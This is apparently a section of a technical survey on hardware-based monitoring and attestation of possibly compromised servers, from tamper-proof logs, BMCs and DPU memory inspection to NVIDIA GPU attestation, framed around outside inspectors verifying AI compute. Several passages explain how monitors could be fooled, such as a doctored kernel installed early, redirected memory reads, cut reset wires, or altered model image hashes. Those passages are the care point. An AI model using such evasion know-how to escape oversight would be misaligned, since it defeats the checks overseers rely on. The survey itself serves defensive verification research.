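An enterprise machine typically produces up to a gigabyte of logs a day, so a 64-gigabyte device would last about two months. When it is nearly full, it stops accepting entries and alerts the administrator to collect the log. The host then pauses any program that attempts an action that must be logged. An intruder who fills the storage before taking over the kernel can halt the machine but cannot overwrite old entries. After taking over the kernel, the intruder can ignore the pause and keep sending entries, but the device discards them.

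Collecting a gigabyte of logs took 26 seconds in the test, excluding network transfer time. But the logs pass through the host, and a compromised host can block them. The administrator then has to recover the machine or fetch the device in person. Ahmad and colleagues suggest adding a network card to the device so that the logs would not have to pass through the host.

Microsoft has since archived the prototype code that Ahmad and colleagues published. The idea does not need special parts. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues spent about €100 to build Socarrat, a write-once USB drive based on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi.

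HardLog's threat model covers a remote intruder, excludes physical attacks, and assumes that the host was uncompromised until the break-in. An owner who wants to deceive an inspector could install a doctored kernel on the first day, and the device would preserve its false entries. The owner would also normally hold the administrator's key. Giving that key to the inspector would stop the owner from deleting entries later, but the entries would still come from the owner's kernel.

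### A disk that keeps old versions

An audit device protects only the log. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) proposed protecting everything on the disk, using a storage device designed on the assumption that the host may be compromised. Whenever the host changes or deletes a file, the device keeps the previous version for a guaranteed period, called the detection window. Investigators can therefore recover the original version of a log file that an intruder edited, as well as attack tools that the intruder saved to the disk and later deleted.

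The device also keeps its own list of every request it receives. Unlike the host's log, this list remains useful after the takeover, because the device records what the host asked it to do. The list may not show who initiated a request, since an intruder can use a legitimate user's identity. It also omits files that the host creates and deletes in its own memory before they reach the disk.

The prototype's protection reduced performance by less than 13% compared with similar unprotected systems. Strunk and colleagues estimated the detection window from three studies of how much data computers write. With 10 gigabytes set aside for old versions, a server writing 143 megabytes a day could keep more than 70 days of history, while one writing a gigabyte a day could keep 10 days. Compression and storing only the differences between versions could make these periods about five times longer.

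Those estimates assume ordinary use. An intruder writing 100 megabytes a second would fill the 10 gigabytes in under two minutes, and the device would have to do one of three things:

- Delete the oldest versions, which lets the intruder destroy the evidence.
- Stop keeping versions, which leaves no record of what the intruder does next.
- Refuse further changes, which stops everyone from working.

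Strunk and colleagues considered all three flawed. They proposed detecting suspicious bursts of writing and slowing the machine responsible, so that a person has time to step in. HardLog can reasonably refuse new entries because a log grows slowly in normal use and the administrator can empty the device before it fills up. Refusing writes is less practical for a disk that holds all of a machine's files.

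### Keys that the machine destroys after use

Forward-secure logging needs no special storage. The machine uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry, attaches the tag, and then replaces the key with a new one derived from it. Anyone who has the new key can calculate later keys but not earlier ones. A trusted server keeps a copy of the starting key to check the log.

Leaving out the encryption that Schneier and Kelsey also apply, their method for entry j is

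Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Dⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Here Dⱼ is the text of the entry, H is a hash function and Aⱼ is the current key. Yⱼ is a running hash that depends on every entry so far. Zⱼ is the tag, a message authentication code (MAC) that nobody can calculate without the key. The machine destroys Aⱼ as soon as it has calculated Aⱼ₊₁.

A small example can replace the hash that updates the key with a simpler rule, which squares the key and takes the remainder after dividing by 77. If the first key is 5, the next is 25. Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves a remainder of 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves 4.

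| Entry | Event | Key used for the tag | Key left on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web server starts | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | Web server runs an unfamiliar program | 25 | 9 |
| 3 | The program contacts an outside address | 9 | 4 |

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 3 and finds the key 4. To make entry 2 look harmless, the intruder needs a new tag made with the key 25, which means working backwards from 4. Trial and error would work with numbers this small, but it would take far too long with a real hash function. The server knows the first key was 5, so it can calculate 25 and 9 and check every tag. If the intruder changes entry 2 anyway, its tag no longer matches, and neither does the tag on entry 3, because the running hash also covers entry 2.

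The intruder can still delete entries 2 and 3. If the machine keeps logging, its next tag uses the key 4 where the server expects 25, so the server can tell that entries are missing, but not what they contained. If the machine logs nothing more, the file ends without the closing record that a finished log should have. A crash can leave a log in the same state, which is why Ahmad and colleagues criticise such schemes for false alarms. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as the writable CD-ROM or paper printout they suggest.

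Forward-secure logging is in everyday use on Linux, where the journald logging service offers it as "sealing". Journald changes its key as time passes instead of after each entry. Poettering explains in a message to the developers' mailing list, *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, that this causes trouble when the clock jumps backwards, because the machine can no longer derive the key for the earlier time.

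The implementation has also had several vulnerabilities, which Dörre and Ottenhues reported in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. According to the Linux distributor SUSE, one flaw let an attacker cut off the end of a sealed log and resume sealing without the integrity check reporting an error. The developers reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability. They later accepted patches from Dörre and Ottenhues, whose scheme is now the basis of journald's sealing.

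The method works only if the machine destroys its old keys, so an owner who controls the software from the start has an easier way around it. The owner can save a copy of each key and rewrite any entry later. Schneier and Kelsey describe a partial remedy in which machines regularly record each other's running hashes. The owner could still log false events, but could not change the log later without contradicting the logs on other people's machines.

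### Resetting the host unless a server authorises it to run

A preserved log shows how an intruder got in, but it doesn't take control back from the intruder. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, by Xu, Huber and colleagues, addresses this with CIDER, the recovery scheme for small networked devices. In their terms, a server dominates a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a limited time. Attestation only lets the server check what the device is running.

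CIDER depends on an authenticated watchdog timer. An ordinary watchdog timer catches crashes but not intruders, because it accepts a signal from the device's own software, which an intruder can send too. The authenticated version accepts only tickets signed by the owner's server. It works as follows:

1. After a reset, a small trusted program runs first. It checks that the server has approved the device's main software, write-protects its own code until the next reset and starts the timer.
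2. The main software takes over. Before the timer runs out, it gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the server with a signed hash of the software.
3. If the server approves, it returns a signed ticket that contains the nonce and the number of seconds to add.
4. The timer checks the ticket and extends the deadline.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device. The trusted program runs again and, if the server demands it, installs new software.

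The timer does not detect a break-in by itself. The signed hash is measured at boot, so an intruder who takes over later can keep collecting tickets until somebody notices and tells the server to stop issuing them. If the last ticket was good for a day, the intruder then has at most a day left. But if approval for the next startup has already been collected, the same vulnerable software can run for one more period. HardLog's log can reveal the break-in, and Ahmad and colleagues list CIDER among the ways to recover a host that withholds its log.

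Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards costing about $15 to $240. The timer used a separate chip that costs less than $3. Even with a new ticket every minute, the average slowdown was at most 0.64%. Startup took 0.3 to 4.3 seconds longer when the device already had approval, and 15 to 30 seconds longer when it had to install a small update.

The drawback of this control is that a device can stop working when its network does. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can block the connection indefinitely, and suggest a restricted safe mode while it is blocked. An elevator, for instance, could keep running without remote diagnostics. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* disputes the claim that recovery is unconditional. It shows that attackers can easily make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and that a weakness in the trusted software could let them block recovery.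 The paper proposes a design that falls back to a minimal working mode. Counting time in that mode as available, the design raised availability during a network attack to 99.95%, from 1.66% with Lazarus, CIDER's successor.

CIDER's threat model also excludes physical attacks. In the prototype, a single wire carries the reset signal from the timer to the main board, and an owner who did not want the device reset could cut it. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for cheap devices because servers already have separate, more expensive management processors for remote control, with their own software and network access.

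## Separate computers inside the server: management controllers and data processing units

A data-centre server contains several small computers that keep running when an intruder takes over the server's operating system. Manufacturers install a management controller so that technicians can repair the machine remotely. Many servers also have a root-of-trust chip, which checks firmware before the machine starts. Cloud companies often add a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. These computers differ in what they can observe and how they can respond.

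| Computer | What it observes | What it can do when the host is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Temperatures, power draw, hardware errors, the server's screen | Switch the server off, reinstall its operating system, replace its firmware |
| Root-of-trust chip | Firmware stored on the mainboard or loaded into a chip | Keep the server from starting, restore clean firmware |
| Data processing unit | Network traffic and, with suitable software, the host's memory | Raise an alarm, cut the server off from the network |

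### The baseboard management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's mainboard that usually has its own copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so administrators can reach it over the network even while the server is off. They send it commands through IPMI, a protocol whose current version dates from 2004, or through a newer one called Redfish. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) lists power, firmware, the remote console and operating system installation among the things a BMC controls.

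An administrator who finds a kernel rootkit on a server can use the BMC to cut the power, attach a clean installation disk over the network and reinstall the operating system. The rootkit cannot stop this, because the BMC does not depend on the kernel. CIDER's timer gives small devices a similar safeguard, but with a BMC, a person normally has to start the recovery.

The BMC is much less useful for detecting the rootkit. It can report that a server is drawing 700 watts, but not which program is using the power. It does not normally inspect the kernel's memory, so it cannot distinguish an infected kernel from a clean one.

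### Chips that check firmware

Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious code from firmware, including the BMC's own. Google designed a chip called Titan for this problem and described it publicly in 2017. Titan sits between the flash memory that holds a server's boot firmware and the components that read it. It lets the rest of the machine start only after it has checked its own code and then the signature on the boot firmware. Each Titan chip also has its own key, which lets Google's systems identify the server.

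Titan is Google's private design, so outsiders have to rely on Google's description of how it works. In 2019 Google and several partners launched OpenTitan, a project that publishes the design of a similar chip for anyone to inspect or manufacture. Publishing the design makes a hidden function easier to find in the design itself, but not in the finished chip.

A chip on the mainboard can check the firmware stored there, but processors and accelerators also run firmware inside their own packages. Caliptra is a root-of-trust circuit that chip makers can build into those packages. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022, and its design is also public. When the chip starts, Caliptra records measurements of the firmware and can sign them with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. Because Caliptra is inside the package, a physical attacker cannot reach it just by tapping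 wires on the mainboard.

All three are concerned with firmware, so they would miss an intruder who alters only the running kernel.

### Protection, detection and recovery

In 2018, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines for this kind of checking, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193). They set out three tasks: protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen, and recovering from them quickly and securely. Electronic Design notes that the guidelines cover the BMC's firmware as well as the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor.

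NIST leaves the choice of mechanism to the manufacturer. On a server with a separate root-of-trust chip, a start could go like this:

1. The power comes on. The root-of-trust chip starts from code in read-only memory and holds the BMC and the main processor in reset.
2. The chip reads the BMC's firmware from flash, checks its signature and confirms that its version is not older than the minimum allowed. If both are in order, it releases the BMC.
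3. It checks the BIOS in the same way and releases the main processor.
4. If a check fails, the chip records the failure and keeps the affected component in reset. It copies a backup from a protected area of flash, checks the backup too, and tries again.
5. While the server runs, the chip blocks writes to the protected parts of flash, except for updates that carry a valid signature.

The last step is protection, steps 2 and 3 are detection, and step 4 is recovery. An intruder who controls the kernel and tries to plant code in the BIOS should fail at the last step. If a bug lets the intruder change the BIOS anyway, the chip detects the change and restores the original at the next start, which may be months later.

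Intel-based machines can divide the same work among features of the processor and the BIOS. *Signed Recovery* assigns protection to signed updates and a feature called BIOS Guard, and detection to Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware to run. Recovery then prevents a permanent denial of service, in which corrupted firmware leaves a machine unable to start.

Manufacturers can meet some of the guidelines without meeting all of them. According to AMI, a company that supplies firmware to server makers, the guidelines define three levels:

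- In a "protected" platform, all critical devices resist unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair themselves.
- In a "recoverable" one, they can detect corruption and repair it.
- In a "resilient" one, they meet every guideline.

A buyer concerned about host compromise should therefore ask which level a server meets and which of its devices the manufacturer counted as critical, because a server whose BIOS recovers automatically may still contain a network card that does not.

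### Inspecting the host from a network card: BlueField

DPUs come closer to what Copilot did, since they can read the host's memory while the host runs. Cloud companies adopted them mainly to move networking and storage work off the main processor. These companies also need somewhere to run security tools on "bare-metal" servers, which a customer rents whole, without the provider's hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA offers two inspection tools, App Shield and Argus, for its BlueField DPU.

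App Shield checks individual programs. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes a sample application that works as follows:

1. While the host is still in a "safe" state, which NVIDIA calls time 0, the administrator runs a tool on it. The tool produces hashes of the chosen program and its libraries, along with a map of the kernel's data structures.
2. The administrator copies these files to the card.
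3. The card reads the program's memory by direct memory access. It hashes the pages that the program should never write to, such as those containing its code.
4. It compares the hashes with the originals and reports how many pages match.
5. It waits, for example three seconds, and repeats the check until one fails.

As with Copilot, the reference values are worthless if an intruder is already in control at time 0.

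Argus takes a wider view. It identifies the host's version of Linux, loads a matching map of the kernel's data structures and uses it to reconstruct lists of processes, network connections and open files. This is how it bridges the semantic gap between raw memory and its meaning. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* lists the resulting alerts, which include:

- a hidden process;
- a process that takes its input from a remote connection, a common sign that an intruder is typing commands;
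- a program or library that was not in the original container image, the package of files from which an application starts;
- a region of memory that has become executable;
- a user who has cleared or disabled the record of typed commands.

These alerts suit AI services because companies often start many copies of a service from one image and expect them all to behave alike. A copy that runs an unexpected program is suspicious even if nobody has seen that program before. Argus also reports which processes use which GPUs, along with the hashes of container images. Other software can compare these hashes with public collections to identify an AI model. This helps with an inventory if the owner is honest, but an owner who wanted to disguise a model could rebuild the image with a trivial change so that its hash no longer matched.

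Argus checks the kernel itself less thoroughly. It reports when a module loads, changes or disappears, but its listed alerts do not include changes to the kernel's code or system call table, which Copilot hashed. A rootkit that altered the table could go undetected until it did something Argus checks for, such as hiding a process. Argus also pauses between scans, so, like Copilot, it can miss brief events.

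Argus's access to memory depends partly on the host. NVIDIA tells administrators to change the host's startup settings to put its IOMMU in passthrough mode, which lets devices use physical memory addresses directly. The kernel that Argus inspects therefore controls the IOMMU, which can block or redirect Argus's reads. Blocking them should produce errors that the card can report. Redirecting them to a clean copy of memory would be harder to sustain against Argus than against Copilot, because a convincing copy would need processes that keep starting and stopping.

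BlueField's usefulness as a monitor also depends on its mode. In NIC mode, it acts as an ordinary network card under the host's full control, and the processors that would run Argus are halted. In zero-trust mode, the card's operating system controls its network functions and enforces network policy. A monitoring arrangement that relies on BlueField has to specify the mode and ensure that the host cannot change it.

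### What the inspection costs

When NVIDIA announced Argus, it promised "zero-overhead" detection up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools that run no agent on the host. It now makes a similar speed claim for BlueField-4, the card for its Vera Rubin systems, but compares it with software-only tools. NVIDIA is the only source for these figures. The overhead is also unlikely to be literally zero, because every read uses some of the host's memory bandwidth.

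The closest published research on BlueField supports a more modest claim. In *BlueGuard*, Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues (2025) describe an inspection system on the older BlueField-2 that detected changes 4.3 times faster than prior work. They report that it could monitor tens of virtual machines without slowing the host. They also used the card to isolate infected machines from the network. Eight of the nine authors worked at NVIDIA.

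*Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, an independent university test of App Shield by Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues, found that the card could list processes and modules frequently. Listing each process's libraries and open handles took too long for continuous monitoring, because the card had to work through the processes one at a time. The researchers also had trouble with newer versions of Windows.

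The best measurements of overhead from outside NVIDIA are for a different design. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary network card to fetch the host's memory and a programmable network switch to analyze it. The switch sends the card a memory address, receives the contents, and works out from them which address to read next. It can therefore follow the kernel's list of processes without using the host's processor.

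The system reduced the throughput of a database and a web server by 0.1% to 5.6%, compared with 20% to 60% for a conventional tool running in the hypervisor. Most of the difference arises because the conventional tool takes processor time from other work. BlueField doesn't use the host's processor either, so its overhead could plausibly be similar, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

The switch, configured with 11 checks, including one for the system call table, detected all six rootkits tested. In another test, a rootkit repeatedly changed a process's privileges and changed them back. The switch caught every change at 200 changes a second, while the hypervisor tool's detection rate fell to about 20% once the rootkit made more than 50 a second. The network card and switch together cost $794 more than ordinary equivalents of the same speed.

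An intruder might try to interfere with the network card instead of hiding from it. In tests of a disconnection attack and a spoofing attack, the system raised an alarm each time. But like App Shield, it relies on the host having started in a known-good state, because it sets up the card's access to memory at startup.

### The controller as a target

A BMC can recover a compromised host only if the BMC itself has not been compromised. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) confirmed that attackers were exploiting CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, the firmware security company that disclosed the flaw that March, reports that it was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

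The flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10, was caused by a faulty identity check. The server's own operating system can send Redfish commands to the BMC over an internal connection, and the BMC's software could treat an outsider's request as if it had come over that connection. The attacker could then, without a password, create an administrator account. SecurityWeek lists the possible consequences as control of the server, malware, altered firmware and physical damage to the mainboard.

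A bug in firmware supplied by AMI affected many server brands. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* lists Asus, ASRock, HPE, Gigabyte, Lenovo, NetApp and Siemens among the makers of affected servers. AMI released patches in March 2025, but each manufacturer had to build them into its own firmware, and customers then had to install the update. CISA confirmed the attacks three months after AMI released the patches, without publicly identifying the attackers or victims.

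A root-of-trust chip would not have prevented these break-ins. The vulnerable firmware was AMI's genuine product with a valid signature, so it would have passed every check at power-on. The chip could still have limited the damage by rejecting altered firmware. Without that protection, an intruder can use a compromised BMC to keep access to the server after the owner has wiped the disks. iLOBleed, a rootkit that researchers found in HPE's BMCs in 2021, blocked firmware updates while making them appear to have succeeded.

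At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, HD Moore of runZero presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs from eight vendors. Most of the flaws had no patch. They affected HPE, Supermicro and Dell products, as well as OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several manufacturers share. Several of the flaws let an attacker run code on the host without a password.

Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that the new flaws Moore found raised the share of BMCs an attacker could enter without cracking a password. On companies' internal networks, the share rose from about 12% to roughly one in three. Among BMCs reachable from the internet, it rose from about 8% to 21%. Some of the servers held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a login page that required no password. One of Supermicro's flaws came from an earlier fix. To stop BMCs from leaking password hashes, the company had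 added a fixed password that attackers could use to get in.

BMCs should not be reachable from the internet, but on many servers the host and the BMC share one network port. If the BMC loses its settings, it can request an address on whatever network that port is connected to. A separate survey by the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet in May 2026. About two-thirds disclosed a password hash before login. The IPMI 2.0 specification causes this leak, so no patch can remove it.

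The hash is harmless if the password is strong, but Lava judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered using common word lists or predictable factory formats. With permission, its researchers tested two servers at an American GPU rental company, and both still had guessable factory passwords. The researchers alerted the company the same day, and it closed the exposure, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

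DPUs have had serious flaws too. In 2026 NVIDIA disclosed two in its network cards, each with a severity score of 9.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), one could let a user with access to a virtual function, a share of the card that a hypervisor assigns to a virtual machine, run code on the card itself. A virtual machine user could also exploit the other, in BlueField-3, Cyber Security News reports. A customer who took over the card could bypass the host's defences completely. With the IOMMU in the passthrough mode that Argus requires, the card may be able to reach all of the host's memory, so an intruder could use the same access that makes the card a good monitor.

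A separate processor therefore protects a monitor from attacks through the host's kernel, but it does not make the monitor itself secure. The monitor's security depends largely on how much code it runs and who can send it requests. A BMC runs a web server, several remote-control protocols and tools for installing software, and any of them may contain an exploitable bug. Copilot's card accepted no requests from the host in standalone mode, and a root-of-trust chip has only a few functions to get right. The BMC is more exposed because it is designed to accept remote commands.

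Administrators can reduce the risk by putting BMCs on an isolated network, replacing factory passwords and installing updates promptly. These measures help protect a server's owner against intruders, but they give an outside inspector no assurance, because the owner legitimately holds the BMC's password, can install software on the DPU and decides what both report.

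## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and firmware

A server's owner decides what its management controller and DPU report, so an outside inspector needs evidence from a component that the owner cannot reprogram. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can provide some, starting with the H100, the first Hopper GPU. Each contains a private key that no software can read, and it can produce a signed report of its identity, firmware and security settings. NVIDIA introduced the feature for confidential computing, so that customers could rent GPUs without trusting the cloud company with their data.

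NVIDIA has published only outlines of how its GPUs prove their identity and firmware. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest by comparing NVIDIA's patents with its open-source driver code and recording the messages between driver and GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gave a first account, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) revised it. The researchers tested an H100 and had to infer some of the steps inside the chip.

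### From power-on to a signed report

Three small processors inside the H100 handle most of its security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and establishes encryption keys with the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the GPU. The third, SEC2, verifies signed commands and erases memory after use.

The path to a signed report runs as follows:

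1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the power comes on, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks it too.
3. The driver places the GSP's firmware in ordinary system memory and tells the FSP where to find it. The FSP copies the first part, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it. That part then loads and checks the rest.
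4. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for this new key.
5. The driver and the GSP set up an encrypted session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. From one shared secret they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
6. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its firmware and driver. It signs the report with the attestation key.

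Step 4 ties the signature to the firmware. If someone changed the firmware used to derive the attestation key, the GPU would derive a different key, and the old certificate would not match it.

The 64 records cover the GPU's firmware and selected registers that show whether the security settings are in force. NVIDIA does not measure all the registers and memory because hashing them would take too long, and nobody could specify the correct values in advance. The hardware lets firmware extend the measurements but not overwrite them.

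Public accounts differ on which processor writes the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as writing it, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the FSP does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because a verifier has to trust both processors anyway.

### Checking the report

The verifier can be a program on the customer's own virtual machine or an online service. It starts with five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two, and the driver supplies the other three, including the root. Since an attacker may control the driver, the verifier replaces that root with a copy it already has. It then checks NVIDIA's revocation service to see whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

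If the certificates pass, the verifier checks the report's signature and nonce, then the measurements. NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. There is one for each driver release and one for each release of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the two matching manifests and compares the values. If any value doesn't match, the GPU fails. If the GPU passes, the customer can switch it to its "ready" state, which is required to run programs in confidential mode.

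The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) performs these checks online and returns a signed result. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave, so customers can verify it too. NVIDIA also collects each GPU's unique identity and the IP address of the request, which gives it a partial record of which chips are in use and where. The record covers only chips whose users request attestation, and the location can be wrong because a request can pass through a relay in another country.

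Other companies build on NRAS. Intel's service (Intel, 2026) verifies the CPU's TEE itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no verdict. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore remains part of the trusted computing base even when someone else does the checking. If NVIDIA published reference values for firmware with a hidden function, every verifier would accept that firmware.

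The name of NVIDIA's "driver" manifest is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed. The reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver. The driver holds the session keys, so this is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the GPU's report alone. The CPU's attestation has to cover the driver.

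### Confidential-computing mode

An H100 can run with confidential computing on, with it off, or in a development mode that lets programmers measure performance in detail. A memory chip on the GPU's board stores the setting, and a change takes effect after a reset that wipes the GPU. A host administrator can change the setting, but the attestation report shows when development mode is on.

The GPU cannot provide the protection alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the host with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The driver and the customer's programs run inside this virtual machine, and the GPU sets aside most of its own memory, for example 90%, as a protected region. A customer's model then reaches the GPU in these steps:

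1. The driver encrypts the model inside the virtual machine, using a session key it shares with the GPU.
2. It places the encrypted copy in a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the copy by direct memory access (DMA), checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. Results return by the same route, with the GPU encrypting and the driver decrypting.

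Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so if the host resends an old message, decryption fails.

A firewall in the GPU blocks the host's direct routes to the protected region and to most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that read the entire 16-megabyte range of registers, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02% with it on, which left 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA does not document what most of these fields do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

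All of this depends on the CPU. The confidential virtual machine holds the session keys and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can also access the data on the GPU.

The mode also hides the workload from monitors. Argus, the inspection tool on NVIDIA's network cards, reads the host's memory by DMA, but the CPU blocks DMA reads of a confidential virtual machine's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also disables its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is running. The management controller can read only basic information about the card's health. These restrictions give cloud customers the privacy they want but deprive an inspector of several sources of evidence about what the chip is doing.

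### Which attacks the design covers

In NVIDIA's threat model, the attacker may control the host's firmware, operating system, hypervisor, peripheral devices and management controller. The attacker may also rewrite the GPU's firmware or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. The design should therefore withstand both a remote intruder and a platform attacker.

It also covers some physical attacks. It treats PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, as untrusted, so someone who probes that link should see only encrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur set the same goal for the bus between the CPU and its memory, but researchers have since undermined it with TEE.fail, a physical attack on that bus.

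NVIDIA's protections don't cover attacks that open the GPU package. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that trying to reach the connections between them would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA therefore leaves this memory unencrypted, which lets the GPU calculate at full speed, and relies on the firewall to keep the host out. A laboratory attacker who did reach those connections could read a model directly.

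Denial of service is out of scope as well, as it is for TEEs in general.

Within these limits, Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data crosses between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA's software encrypted the bulk of the data, but the researchers found several weaknesses around it:

- The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP but not the queue that holds them. A host can see when commands are waiting, and by changing the queue's pointers it may be able to reorder, repeat or skip them.
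- Transfers between the driver and the GSP take longer when they are larger. In a record of 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host could estimate sizes from the timing.
- SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. When it finishes erasing memory, its completion signal therefore travels unprotected, and the host could tamper with it.

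An attacker can easily find the queue because its table of memory addresses begins with the table's own address. They can search memory for a page whose first entry matches the page's location.

A host can alter the pointers that direct SEC2 to its commands, but SEC2 rejects any command without a valid signature. The researchers' 2025 paper treated this weakness as denial of service, and so out of scope, but their 2026 paper counts it as a partial loss of integrity.

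None of these findings let the researchers obtain a customer's data or forge a report. But they could not determine how well NVIDIA protects ordinary computing jobs, because the relevant part of the driver is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### What changed in Blackwell and Vera Rubin

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100, which isn't enough for large models. NVIDIA later added a mode for eight Hopper GPUs, but it left NVLink, the fast connection between them, unencrypted for speed. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink.

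| System | GPUs protected together | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first releases | 1 | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

Blackwell's hardware also supports TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and firmware, then give the device direct access to its private memory while the PCIe hardware encrypts the link. This would remove the staging buffer and its software encryption. The CPU and its firmware must also support TDISP, and software support has lagged behind the hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support in February 2026, and NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

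The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every bus. It has since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a chip because a verifier with 72 valid reports must also establish that all 72 GPUs are in that rack and connected to each other. In the summary of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, list binding separate components into one trusted system as an open problem. Without that binding, an owner could relay a report from a GPU elsewhere or substitute one component for another.

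### What the protection costs

How much protection slows a job depends mainly on how often the CPU and GPUs have to communicate. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing small slowdowns, but they also report the large ones. NVIDIA published its own test of the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

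| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on B300s, 14 settings (NVIDIA) | 1.0–7.5% |
| Serving a model on four B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1.5% |
| Serving a model on eight B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 3% |
| Serving a model on one B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 35–39% |
| Training on eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% |

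NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The average across its 14 settings was about 96%.

Standard software loses so much performance in confidential mode because the mode disrupts the timing between the CPU and GPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step of text generation while the GPU's latest output is still on its way back. In confidential mode the CPU has to wait for that output, so the two take turns. Each task the CPU gives the GPU also has to cross an encrypted channel. On a B200, this raised the time needed to start a task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation, which involves about 181 such tasks and took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it. The slower starts account for roughly 2,200 of the 3,700 extra microseconds. When the program recorded all the tasks in advance and started them with a single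 command, the protected version was about 4% slower. In actual serving on one B200, this technique and patches to the serving software together cut the loss to under 1%.

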